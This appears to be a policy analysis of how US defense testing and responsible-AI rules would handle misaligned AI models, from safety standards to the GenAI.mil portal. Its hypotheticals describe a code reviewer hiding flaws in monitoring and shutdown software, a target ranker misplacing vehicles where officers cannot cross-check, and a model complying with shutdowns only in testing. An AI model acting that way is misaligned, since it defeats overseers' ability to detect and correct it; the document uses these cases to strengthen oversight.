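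| Software's control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts with no assured chance of safe intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Acts, but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Needs someone or something else to complete its command, with redundant safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Only informs decisions, with no action needed to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
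| Has no effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the "level of rigor", which is how much analysis the program must do. At index 1, engineers must analyze the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and conduct in-depth safety testing. At index 2 they don't have to analyze the code, and at index 3 they don't have to analyze the detailed design either. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires neither analysis nor testing.

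The munition can kill people, so the severity is catastrophic. If nobody can reliably intervene once it starts its dive, the index is 1. Adding a supervisor who has time to abort moves it to the second row, but the index is still 1. If the program leaves any of the index 1 tasks unspecified or unfinished, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high, even if the munition has not malfunctioned. The program manager must then either fund the missing work or prepare a formal acceptance of a high risk.

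That principle is useful for misalignment because it treats ignorance about dangerous software as a risk. But the tasks suit conventional software. A language model's behavior comes from billions of numbers set in training, and the code that runs them is comparatively short. A team could read all of the code, complete the index 1 tasks as written and still learn nothing about what the model is disposed to do. A stricter engineer could argue that the trained numbers are part of the design, that nobody has adequately analyzed them, and that the risk must therefore stay high. The 2012 text doesn't settle whether analyzing the code is enough.

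A speaker at a 2023 conference of the NDIA, a defense industry association, noted that the standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning and was under revision. By 2024, according to other NDIA slides, developers of a safety course were combining the amended standard with separate guidance on the level of rigor for machine learning. Whether the stricter reading has any practical effect will probably depend on how far that guidance covers dispositions.

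The standard also grades software by what it does in a particular system, so one frontier model could have an index of 1 in the munition and 5 in an office chatbot. Even when the risk is rated high, an official with the proper authority can accept it once a representative of the users has formally agreed.

### The manual on testing AI

DoD Manual 5000.101, which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets procedures for applying the general duty to test to AI. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center, presented it as current policy in a mid-2025 briefing, and the department does not appear to have replaced it since. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, so its procedures do not bind the testers of a typical frontier model, but they are a reasonable guide to what the department might ask for if it extended them to such models.

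Several of the directive's testing provisions could produce evidence about a model's dispositions. Testers must record unexpected outcomes and measure how often a system performs unintended tasks. The Department of Defense also suggests differential testing, which compares the outputs of similar systems and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault. If one model reviews software and fails to report flaws in monitoring programs, a second model that reports them will reveal the omission. However, two models from the same laboratory might have learned the same disposition, in which case their outputs would agree and the test would not detect it.

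Test organizations are also supposed to help write contracts that give them access to a developer's training data, training methods and trained parameters (the numbers that make up the model). With this access, testers could look inside a model for signs of aims that its behavior doesn't show. The manual's stated purpose for the access is narrower, to evaluate the developer's performance results. But the directive separately requires weapons to use technologies that relevant personnel can audit and explain, which gives testers an argument for looking inside the model too.

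The manual notes that training the same model twice on the same data can produce two different models. A clean result for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, even if the developer changes nothing else.

Programs may not fully follow the department's documents. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by Congress's watchdog in which officials said that AI weapons and projects did not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines.

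### The operator as safeguard

The department's response to worries about what its tests might miss is that people remain in charge. After Trump ordered the rewrite of the directive, an official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that operators and their chain of command, not the software, are responsible for whether the military uses AI tools lawfully. The official added that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop.

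The second claim goes further than the 2023 text. The directive requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it permits autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets. Just Security notes that the phrase has no formal definition. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. According to NOTUS, the Senate's draft defense bill would forbid using AI to plan attacks unless the process includes appropriate levels of human judgment, but the bill doesn't explain what that judgment would involve either.

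The argument for relying on people is still serious. An officer who must approve each attack can stop a model from bombing a hospital, whatever the model's aims, provided the officer can see that it is a hospital. Commanders can also restrict a weapon to places where mistakes would do little harm, and clear responsibility gives them a reason to be careful. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the directive's 2023 version, told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritize reliability in its weapons, and that Congress could usefully put the human role in decisions about force into law.

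But making an operator responsible does not give them the means to notice a misaligned model. The operator needs information from a source other than the model, and enough time and a reason to check it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. An officer using such software may see only the information it selects for display.

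Suppose the target ranker misplaces one vehicle in every list of 40, and the officer checks four vehicles at random against other intelligence. The chance of checking the misplaced one is 4/40, or 10 percent. Over 20 lists, the chance of finding at least one such error is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. But a single error found in 20 lists would look like an ordinary mistake, and a scheming model could reduce the chance of being caught to zero by misplacing only vehicles on which the officer has no other intelligence.

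The commander's decision to use the weapon at all has a similar weakness, because it depends on the test results. If the tests missed the disposition, even a careful commander will rely on a report that omits it.

Military Standard 882E treats human vigilance as a weak protection. It ranks ways of reducing risk from most to least effective, starting with designing out the hazard and ending with signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For hazards that could cause catastrophic or critical mishaps, the Department of Defense advises against relying on that last group alone. Training an operator to watch for odd behavior falls in that group, while a separate program that enforces the munition's boundary is an engineered feature, which ranks two steps higher.

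The department could at least measure how well people perform this role. DoD Manual 5000.101 tells testers to evaluate users' ability to recognize and react to unexpected behavior. Testers could alter a ranker to place certain targets too low, give it to officers without telling them about the change, and count how many noticed. If 12 out of 50 did, the department could estimate that operators miss this kind of misalignment about three times in four.

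## The Pentagon AI office's testing and responsible-AI tools

A program office planning a trial like the one with the altered target ranker could turn to CDAO for help. CDAO offers planning guides, test software and questionnaires on responsible use. One questionnaire is for generative AI, which DoD Manual 5000.101 excludes from its scope.

### Guides for planning a test

In May 2024 CDAO published its testing guidance as four frameworks, covering the AI model, system integration, human users and operations. CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* page subtitles each one "What to Consider in a Test & Evaluation Strategy". A program office starts with a description of its system and mission, works through the topics in the frameworks, and produces a plan for tests that it still has to run.

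Model testers might give the target ranker old sensor reports and compare its lists with those of experienced officers. CDAO places data integrity, bias, resilience and drift at this level of testing. Drift is a change in conditions that makes a model's training out of date, such as an enemy repainting its vehicles. Integration testers would connect the ranker to live sensor feeds and the artillery unit's computers, then check that the combined system works reliably and securely.

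Human-factors tests would measure how much officers trust the ranker, how much mental effort it requires and how well they understand its output. Operational testers would run a realistic mission against a realistic adversary and judge whether the system is effective, suitable and able to survive attack.

Trust is easy to misread in such a test. If the ranker gives a sensible list 39 times out of 40, officers will tend to trust it, whether the fortieth list is a mistake or the result of a bad disposition. Testers would learn more by checking whether officers trust the ranker less for the kinds of target it ranks badly, but they can only measure that if they already know which kinds those are.

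CDAO designed its guidance for working testers with no background in machine learning. In a February 2024 briefing, CDAO said it wanted to help them reach "an ~80-90% solution" and listed their lack of maturity and knowledge about AI among its main problems. The 80-90% goal is reasonable, since most faults in most systems are ordinary. But finding a disposition that appears only in rare circumstances takes a lot of expertise, so it probably belongs to the 10 or 20 percent that the guidance leaves out.

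The same briefing lists "Gamification & Reward Hacking" among the features of AI that make existing testing problems worse, which is the closest it comes to discussing misalignment. The general remedies on the slide are to start testing earlier in development and keep testing after deployment.

Drawing on its own work with AI programs, CDAO also advised testers to hold back data for later use, because they will almost certainly divide it badly the first time. It warned that "your starting metrics will not be the correct metrics for the system." A program that took this advice would expect to revise its measures as it learned more about a model. It could then add a measure of a worrying disposition partway through without admitting that the original plan was defective.

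### Software for testing models

The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) is a set of software libraries for testing AI models. A tester supplies a model and labeled test data, then chooses the metrics. The libraries run the model on the data, which they often alter first, and produce scores, images or a finished report. The February 2024 briefing lists these among JATIC's tools.

| Software | What it does | What the tester gets |
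|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Armory | Attack the model with altered inputs | Performance under attack |
| Natural Robustness Toolkit and rAI Toolbox | Simulate disturbances, such as those a real sensor would produce | Performance in poor conditions |
| XAI Toolkit | Estimates which parts of an image influenced the model's answer | A heat map laid over the image |
| Dataset analysis library | Compares sets of data | Measures of similarity, drift and complexity |
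| Terminus | Divides data for training and testing | Sets with a fair mix of subclasses |
| RealLabel | Compares the model's answers with the labels | A list of labels that may be wrong |

The attack software is the most promising of these for finding hidden faults, because it searches for bad cases instead of sampling typical ones. Given an image x with the correct label y, a common form of attack looks for the small change δ that does the most damage:

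maximize L(f(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here f(x + δ) is the model's answer to the altered image, L measures how wrong that answer is, and ε limits the size of the change. Suppose the munition's vision model recognizes 95 of 100 armored vehicles in the original images but only 60 after the attack. Its accuracy under attack is then 60 percent for that value of ε.

However, this search covers only small changes to images that the testers already have. The munition in the previous section dives at doubtful shapes when its video link is down, and changing pixels does not take down the link. The software might find this fault very quickly if engineers also let it vary the link's status, but they would need some reason to include that.

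The heat maps have a similar limitation. One way to make a heat map is to cover each part of an image in turn and record how much the model's confidence falls. If the model mistook a tractor under a tarpaulin for an armored vehicle, the map might show that the outline of the tarpaulin led to the mistake. It would not show why the munition acts on that mistake only when nobody is watching.

RealLabel could remove evidence of a fault if testers used it carelessly. If the model calls a tractor an armored vehicle, RealLabel may list the correct label, "tractor", as a possible mistake. A person can see from the image that the label is right. But checking a label for a subtle software flaw might take a specialist several hours, and a hurried tester might instead accept the model's answer and change the label.

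In February 2024 CDAO said that JATIC was "focused entirely" on testing models rather than whole systems, and was starting with models that classify images or find objects in them. One reason for focusing on models was that the same tests can serve many missions, whereas later stages of testing require knowledge of a particular field. CDAO now describes JATIC as a source of products for testing models, without limiting it to images or mentioning language models. The software listed in 2024 clearly suits the munition's vision model, but mostly doesn't suit the target ranker and the office chatbot, which process text.

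JATIC could still be useful for repeating tests that others have written. CDAO built the libraries to work with the software engineers use to train and manage models, so a test plan can run automatically and a dashboard can compare many models on the same cases. For offices without such software, CDAO offers a ready-made platform, RAVEN.

If researchers wrote 500 scenarios in which a model appears to be unobserved, a program office could run them on every version a laboratory delivered. It might find that the model misbehaved in 5 scenarios before an update and 30 after it, even though its accuracy had not changed. The software in the briefing can run this comparison but does not include the scenarios.

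Attack software automates a narrow form of red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. Human red-teamers can try more than small changes to an input, such as persuading a chatbot over a long conversation. CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* lists a red-teaming guidebook for teams of humans and machines among the office's planned additions. The guidebook's value for detecting misalignment would depend on which failures it covers. A team told to extract secret information from a chatbot may never check whether the chatbot gives worse advice when the prompt suggests nobody will review its answers.

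### The five ethical principles

CDAO's responsible-AI tools are based on five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. The principles apply to both combat and non-combat functions, according to the Department of Defense's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?*. They therefore cover the cyber agent and the office chatbot, both of which Directive 3000.09 excludes.

"Responsible" means people use appropriate judgment and care and remain responsible for AI. "Equitable" means the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias. "Traceable" means the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation. "Reliable" means each AI capability has well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses. "Governable" means people can keep the capability to its intended functions and stop it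 if necessary.

Methods for testing bias could expose some misaligned models. To check a medical model for bias, testers calculate its error rate separately for different groups of patients. They could do the same for the misaligned software reviewer described earlier, which missed 19 of 100 flaws, by grouping the flaws by type of software. They would find that it caught none of the 19 flaws in software that monitors AI systems or shuts them down, and all 81 flaws in other software. But they would see this difference only if they had thought to treat monitoring and shutdown software as a separate group.

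Traceability would help an investigator more directly, because a model's training data and methods can suggest what dispositions it may have learned. But the laboratory that built a commercial frontier model holds most of this information. Under the principle, staff need only an "appropriate understanding", which could mean anything from reading the laboratory's summary to examining its training records.

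The reliability principle suits a missile seeker better than a general-purpose model. If the department defines a chatbot's use as "drafting and summarizing documents", that use covers both a report on the cafeteria and a report on whether to keep using the chatbot. Testers might try a hundred documents like the cafeteria report and none about the chatbot's future, and they would still have tested it within its defined use.

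### What "Governable" gives a tester to measure

The Department of Defense's definition of "Governable" requires an AI capability to fulfill its intended functions and to be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences. It also requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves.

Deactivation is the easiest of these to test. Operators can send a shutdown command in many conditions and record how often it works and how long it takes. If it works in 300 out of 300 trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about 1 percent of the time in such conditions. A command that failed 1 percent of the time would have only about a 5 percent chance (0.99^300) of working all 300 times.

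That conclusion assumes that the trials resemble later use. A scheming model with control over the computer that runs it might allow every shutdown in testing, then interfere with an important one in real use. As with the munition's boundary, the evidence is stronger if a separate device carries out the shutdown command, for example by cutting the power.

Detecting unintended consequences is harder to measure. The department's example is an object-tracking project that uses "competence estimation" tools, which estimate whether a system is competent to decide a given case. One of these is uncertainty quantification, which attaches a level of confidence to each answer. Another is out-of-distribution detection, which compares a new input with the training data and flags the input if the two differ too much. This could warn an operator when a tracking system trained in the desert is being used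 in snow.

These tools are good at catching an incapable model but poor at catching a misaligned one. The misaligned software reviewer passed 910 of the 1,000 pieces of software, and 891 of those (97.9 percent) were sound. Testers check calibration by comparing a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. If the reviewer reported 98 percent confidence each time it passed a piece, it would look almost perfectly calibrated, even though it missed every flaw in monitoring software.

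Testers could find the problem by checking the reviewer's calibration on monitoring software separately. If 60 of the 910 pieces were monitoring software, only 41 of those were sound, or 68 percent, far below the 98 percent that the reviewer reported. Out-of-distribution detection might miss the problem, because the reviewer could have seen plenty of monitoring software in training. The reviewer is competent to judge these cases but does not report what it finds.

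The department acknowledges that competence estimation covers only part of the clause on unintended consequences. It also says that matching each principle to available tools revealed gaps where no adequate tool existed yet.

A tester could also measure detection by having a colleague plant 50 unintended actions in the records of an AI agent's work, such as opening files that its task did not require. If the monitoring software flagged 40 of them, its detection rate would be 80 percent, and records with no planted actions would show how often it raised false alarms. This test would fit the wording of the principle well. Because it would measure the system around the model, officials could use it to estimate how likely they were to notice misbehavior, but not how likely the model was to misbehave.

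Testers can therefore use the principle mostly to measure the means of stopping or noticing a bad act. To measure a disposition, they would first have to decide which unintended behavior worried them and create circumstances that might bring it out.

### The Responsible AI Toolkit

CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023) is the office's main attempt to put the principles into practice. It combines questions for a team to answer at each stage of a project with a list of more than 70 tools that help answer them. Each question is tagged with the team members who should handle it, so a program manager, a data engineer and a lawyer can each see which questions are theirs.

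The questions belong to an assessment called SHIELD, which has six steps. A team buying the software reviewer might go through them as follows.

The team starts by identifying the applicable laws, policies and ethical principles, and the possible harms and benefits. It writes each risk as a short "statement of concern", such as "The reviewer may pass over flaws in software that monitors AI systems." A companion guide sorts sources of risk into social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability factors. The reviewer's disposition would fit under technological or operational factors, but neither label would prompt the team to think of it.

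Next, the team decides how to measure each concern. In this example, it might require the reviewer's recall for monitoring software to be at most five percentage points below its recall for other software. The team then tries to reduce the risk, perhaps by having a second model check the same programs, and evaluates whether the result meets the requirement.

The fifth step is to organize the documents, share lessons and record where better assessment methods are needed. The last step is to monitor the system in use for a decline in performance. If the reviewer had passed over these flaws from the beginning, its performance would not decline, so this monitoring might reveal nothing.

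SHIELD can therefore cover misalignment well if someone on the team raises it at the start. The team would then state the concern in writing, choose a measure for it, test for it and keep a record. If nobody raises it, the team can complete all six steps conscientiously without considering the model's aims, which is the more likely outcome for a team that has never heard of evaluation awareness.

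Some questions are labeled "GATE", meaning the team should address them before moving to the next stage. In some cases the team must decide for itself what that requires, including the measure and the threshold. The Department of Defense reasons that people who know the project can best judge what is appropriate, but this also lets the people who want the system decide how good it has to be.

The department planned to add a tool to make someone accountable for setting the gates and passing through them. It also promised guidance on benchmarks for common uses. In the shortened toolkit, which consists mainly of the gates, moving on with an unresolved issue is "not recommended".

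Suppose the team finds that the reviewer's recall is zero for monitoring software and 100 percent for the rest. The gate is still unresolved, but a program manager determined to use the reviewer can go ahead because the toolkit has no legal or policy authority. The team could also change the threshold or decide that the concern no longer applies.

The finding would still be recorded, and the record might influence someone with the authority to act on it. The department says the toolkit's documents can support legal reviews and reviews for an authorization to operate, which software needs to run on the department's networks. An official who read about the reviewer's odd results could refuse that authorization if the rules allowed it.

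However, the department presents this documentation largely as a way for projects to show due diligence and "successfully defend design decisions". A team has little reason to include in it an alarming result it wasn't required to look for.

### The generative-AI toolkit

CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced a version of the toolkit for frontier models on 11 December. The memo in the title had given the military services and agencies guidance on the risks of generative AI, and the toolkit was supposed to turn that guidance into specific assessments.

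The generative version keeps the structure and much of the content of the original toolkit. CDAO changed some questions, added others, and added 33 tools for risks specific to generative AI. The announcement does not list those risks, but they very likely include hallucination (stating invented facts) and prompt attacks (inputs written to make a model ignore its instructions), because these are among the best-known faults of language models.

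The announcement describes a screening guide that helps users decide whether generative AI is the right technology for a task. For example, an office that wants to count its spare parts would do better with an ordinary database. The guide can give a team a reason to reject a language model before testing begins, but that reason is the model's poor fit for the task. If a language model suits the task, the guide might pass a misaligned model as readily as an aligned one.

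CDAO intended the toolkit to support a "federated approach", in which the services and agencies govern their own projects. Radha Plumb, then the office's head, said that turning the department's rules into a toolkit would help ensure rapid deployment. Both aims are understandable in an organization with thousands of offices, but under federated governance two offices can assess the same frontier model at the same time, with different questions and thresholds, and reach opposite conclusions.

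### Which risks the documents name

CDAO's public descriptions of its tools show which risks the office emphasizes. The table covers the 2024 briefing, the testing page, the announcements of the frameworks and the generative-AI toolkit, and the introductions to the Responsible AI Toolkit.

| Risk | Named? | Method or software given for it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor performance in realistic use | Yes | Representative missions against realistic adversaries |
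| Drift | Yes | Dataset analysis library |
| Bias | Yes | Terminus, for balanced test data |
| Weakness in poor conditions | Yes | Natural Robustness Toolkit, rAI Toolbox |
| Deliberate attack on the model | Yes | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, Armory |
| Acting beyond its competence | Yes | Uncertainty quantification, out-of-distribution detection |
| Reward hacking | Yes | None |
| Unintended consequences or behavior | Yes | Competence estimation, in part |
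| Hallucination | No | None |
| Prompt attacks | No | None |
| Deception by the model | No | None |
| Misaligned goals | No | None |
| Loss of control | No | None, though "Governable" requires a means of deactivation |

The documents name eight of these 13 risks. They give a method or software that directly addresses six of the eight, and a partial one for unintended behavior. The full toolkits contain many more questions than their introductions do, and some may address the other five risks. The generative version almost certainly addresses hallucination. But CDAO did not highlight deception or misaligned goals.

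These documents use the words "goals" and "alignment", but neither use addresses misaligned models. The toolkit's introduction takes its definition of AI from the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019. That definition includes software agents that achieve goals by perceiving, planning and acting. The department's definition therefore recognizes that an AI system can have goals, but the introduction does not mention the risk that they might be the wrong ones. "Alignment" refers to whether a project agrees with the ethical principles. A project could be aligned in this sense, with all its paperwork in order, and still use a misaligned model.

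### Who has to use the tools

The Department of Defense calls the Responsible AI Toolkit "voluntary", so projects that involve AI may ignore it. CDAO wanted to go further with its testing guidance, and its 2024 briefing mentions turning best practices into policy, which would give testers more power in negotiations with program offices. But the frameworks are lists of things to consider, and JATIC is software that testers can choose to install.

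The ethical principles have more force for autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires projects to show plans for following the principles, and the department suggests using the toolkit to do so. When the department wrote the toolkit's introduction, it was also preparing a package of supporting documents for the directive's reviews. A senior reviewer could therefore ask how the munition's developers planned to detect unintended consequences and withhold approval if the answer was poor. The same principle applies to the chatbot's developers, but they would not face that question from the senior reviewers.

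CDAO still listed JATIC and all four frameworks on its testing page in July 2026, six months after the department issued a new AI strategy. The department's web page for the toolkit refers to the "DoW AI Ethical Principles", so CDAO kept both the toolkit and the principles after the department adopted its new name in September 2025. The pages show that project teams can still use these tools, but not how many do.

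On the toolkit's page, CDAO calls it a "self-evaluation resource" and a "Minimum Viable Product", a software term for the simplest version worth releasing. CDAO used the same term for the original version and promised to keep improving it as the field evolved.

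## Task Force Lima and how language models reach military users

An AI lab's newest language model reaches a headquarters clerk through purchasing and security decisions, mostly without a weapon review. In August 2023, the Pentagon set up Task Force Lima and began working out how to make those decisions.

### What the task force did and found

Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks founded Task Force Lima with the 2023 memo *Establishment of CDAO Generative AI and Large Language Models Task Force*. She asked it to "develop, evaluate, recommend, and monitor" generative AI across the department, speed up promising projects, connect teams that were working separately and encourage responsible use. Hicks acknowledged "significant new risks", but the memo gave the task force no authority to approve or refuse a model. It could only offer guidance and make recommendations to the bodies that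 set policy.

By December 2024, units were piloting generative AI, according to CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary*. The department had a dashboard showing which language-model platforms had security approval. It also had two experimental chatbots, NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, on its own systems, which gave staff an alternative to pasting sensitive information into commercial services.

CDAO named four technical problems that restrict where the department can use the technology: hallucinations, "the lack of explainability", security vulnerabilities and "limited test and evaluation techniques". For example, a chatbot might cite a regulation that doesn't exist, and it might be impossible to find out why. An outsider might hide an instruction in a document the chatbot reads. Testers would have no established way to estimate how often either happens.

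CDAO framed hallucination, poor explainability and weak test methods as limits of the technology at the time. It expected industry and academia to reduce them, and said that work on hallucination had already begun. Until then, CDAO said, leaders should use generative AI only for tasks that suit it, and users should learn its weaknesses. The security problem concerns attackers outside the model. In the summary, CDAO did not discuss deception, loss of control, or whether a model might have aims of its own.

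This omission matters because waiting for a better version may not fix misalignment. Waiting is a reasonable response to hallucination if developers are steadily reducing it, but a more capable model does not necessarily have better aims, and it may be better at hiding bad ones.

CDAO recommended placing test teams inside pilot projects, which could help expose a misaligned model because testers could watch it do real work for months. Most of its other recommendations would bring models to users faster, through provisional security approvals on the main cloud services, licenses for frontier models, more computing power and simpler policies.

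CDAO also recommended closing the task force and took the lead on all eight continuing jobs. DOT&E would help CDAO monitor and adopt new methods for testing generative AI, and the department's chief information officer would help make security approvals more efficient. None of the jobs was to test each new frontier model before the department used it.

### The 30-day rule and the Barrier Removal Board

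In a new AI strategy issued on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told CDAO to arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). Meeting this deadline is also "a primary procurement criterion", so a laboratory that delivers quickly has an advantage in winning contracts.

Hegseth made "model objectivity" another primary criterion and gave CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for it. He wanted to exclude models whose "ideological 'tuning'" makes their answers less truthful. Such benchmarks test a model's disposition to answer in certain ways. They would be relevant to misalignment if they included questions such as whether the department should replace the model, but political questions are more likely.

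Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." If he meant the alignment of AI models, he was telling officials to accept some misalignment to move faster. But he may have meant agreement among offices and policies, since he uses "aligned" and "aligns" in that sense elsewhere in the memo. Either way, officials who wanted to hold back a model because of a worrying result could expect colleagues to quote the sentence against them.

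The strategy lists testing and security approvals among the "blockers" to eliminate. The under secretary for research and engineering runs a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement not in statute. Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

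The board could use this power to waive most of the testing rules that might apply to a language model, because DoD Manual 5000.101 and Directive 3000.09 are department policies. Hegseth did not explain how the board's power fits with the directive's own waiver, which leaves the testing requirements in place. The board cannot waive requirements that Congress has written into law. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for military program managers, presents the 30-day rule alongside binding requirements in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026.

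A board that considers waiving a test usually knows how long the test would take but not what it would find. For example, a program manager may tell the board that a trial of the software reviewer would delay it by six weeks, while the flaws in monitoring software are still unknown.

### From release to military user

Suppose a laboratory releases a new version of the misaligned software reviewer, which is good at reporting flaws, except those in software that monitors AI systems or shuts them down. Someone could stop this version at any of six points.

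| Step | Who could stop the model | Evidence that person would probably hold |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The laboratory | Training records and its own test results |
| Purchase | CDAO and contracting officials | The laboratory's benchmark scores, an objectivity score and the delivery date |
| Security approval | The authorizing official | Results of security tests |
| Addition to a portal or classified network | CDAO and the network's managers | The security approval and figures on use |
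| Assignment to a job | The military service or agency | Benchmarks for that job and a list of known risks |
| Daily work | The user | The model's answers |

The laboratory that sells a model has the most evidence about it and also profits from the sale, yet buyers depend heavily on the laboratory's scores. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, call this arrangement "rent-a-bench", because the department relies on vendors' benchmarks instead of owning its methods and test facilities. Even an honest laboratory would report a good overall score if it had not thought to group flaws by type of software.

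The reviewer then needs a security approval called an authority to operate. An authorizing official decides whether the software would expose the network to attack. Testers might check whether it sends data back to the laboratory, who can log in and whether it contains known flaws. The Defense Information Systems Agency and the National Security Agency take part in this testing for GenAI.mil, the department's main AI portal, according to a former defense official cited in Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026).

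The reviewer would probably pass, since it makes no suspicious connections and only leaves some flaws out of its reports. An authorizing official who knew about the omissions would have a security reason to refuse it, because an attacker could exploit the unreported flaws. But finding the omissions requires testing the reviewer's work. Kane and Chaudhry similarly distinguish security approval, which determines whether a system endangers its network, from capability evaluation, which examines whether the system does what the vendor claims and how it fails.

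Security approval is narrow in scope but can take 12 to 18 months, according to Kane and Chaudhry. No department decision-maker in a mid-2026 survey reported a time under six months. To deploy a new version within 30 days, officials would therefore need to rely on an earlier approval or grant a provisional one. If the earlier approval covers the new version, the authorizing official may never review what changed in the model.

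GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Two months later it had more than a million users, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, which also announced that ChatGPT would be added. In mid-June, OpenAI expected to launch it in early July, according to Konkel and Kelley's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (2026). ChatGPT arrived on 31 August, more than six months after the announcement and after what Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) describes as months of security testing.

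The delay shows that security testers can still hold up a model, at least when its vendor is new to the portal. Updates from an established vendor may move much faster. With Grok, the portal now has models from three suppliers. If each released a new version every three months, one would arrive each month on average, and the 30 days for each version would end at about the time the next arrived.

An official said in September 2026 that about 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the GenAI.mil portal, and that half a million used generative AI nearly every day. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) also reports that personnel have created 100,000 agents on the portal, and that officials plan to bring frontier models to the secret and top-secret networks and to special access programs.

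At this scale, a model can misbehave too rarely for testers or users to notice, but often enough to matter. Suppose half a million people each ask ten questions a day, and a model misbehaves on one question in 100,000. A test with 1,000 typical questions would have about a 1 percent chance of triggering the misbehavior. Across all users, the model would misbehave about 50 times a day, but an average user would encounter this once in 10,000 working days, or about 40 years. Analysts with access to everyone's conversations might detect the pattern if they knew what to look for.

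The department grades its computer systems by "impact level". The models on GenAI.mil have cleared level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Level 6 covers secret data, and level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026). On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their AI at levels 6 and 7 "for lawful operational use". The eight include OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft but not Anthropic (DefenseScoop, 2026, *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies, excluding Anthropic*).

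Language models on these networks already do work like that of the hypothetical target ranker. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven, Palantir's targeting software, to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of this year's campaign against Iran. By September the department had moved Maven to other companies' models. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better and found Grok far faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). An officer could not learn from either remark whether a new model ranks certain targets too low, though the department may have stronger evidence that it keeps secret.

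The service or agency that wants to use a model for a particular job has the best opportunity to ask about the model's dispositions. An instruction on software, in force since 8 September 2026, requires these organizations to determine the risks of each use of AI, verify before deployment that performance benchmarks and risk reduction are sufficient, and then monitor performance against those benchmarks. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the instruction treats AI-written code as "unverified input" and requires a person to approve AI changes to security- or safety-critical functions.

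This helps against a model that writes bad code, but less against the misaligned reviewer, which can pass a flawed monitoring program without proposing any change for a person to approve. However, the instruction also requires teams to record which models and versions they used to generate or test software. An investigator who later discovered that the reviewer was misaligned could use those records to trace the programs it had checked.

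Users are the last people with a chance to stop a model, and they see only part of its behavior. They may also be under pressure to keep using it. One official told Vincent that staff had to run a product through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office.

### Fewer testers

The two offices that inherited Task Force Lima's work on test methods have since lost people. CDAO's Responsible AI Office began building clearer testing processes in spring 2026 but then lost staff to a resignation program and a return-to-office order, according to Kane and Chaudhry.

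Hegseth's May 2025 order called for DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. A defense official told DefenseScoop that the office previously had 82 civilians and 12 military personnel, so this would be a 52 percent cut. Senator Warren's office (2025) put the staff cut at 74 percent. GAO counted authorized civilian positions instead of people and found 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 (down two-thirds) and 45 in January 2026 (down about half from May).

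Hegseth said that the functions he was cutting slowed the fielding of good weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Those savings would be most of the testing office's budget, but Congress gave the office nearly as much for 2026 as it had in 2025. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) shows the large cut in the 2027 budget request.

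| DOT&E budget, in millions of dollars | 2025 actual | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test and evaluation | 136.2 | 151.5 | 101.4 |
| Live-fire test and evaluation | 109.6 | 108.1 | 11.0 |
| Operational test activities and analyses | 102.9 | 76.5 | 0 |
| Total | 348.7 | 336.1 | 112.4 |

The request is 67 percent below the 2026 total. The live-fire line would fall by 90 percent, but it pays for work such as shooting at vehicles to see whether their crews would survive, which has little to do with language models. The cuts to the other two lines, which together would fall by 56 percent, from $228 million to $101 million, matter more for AI.

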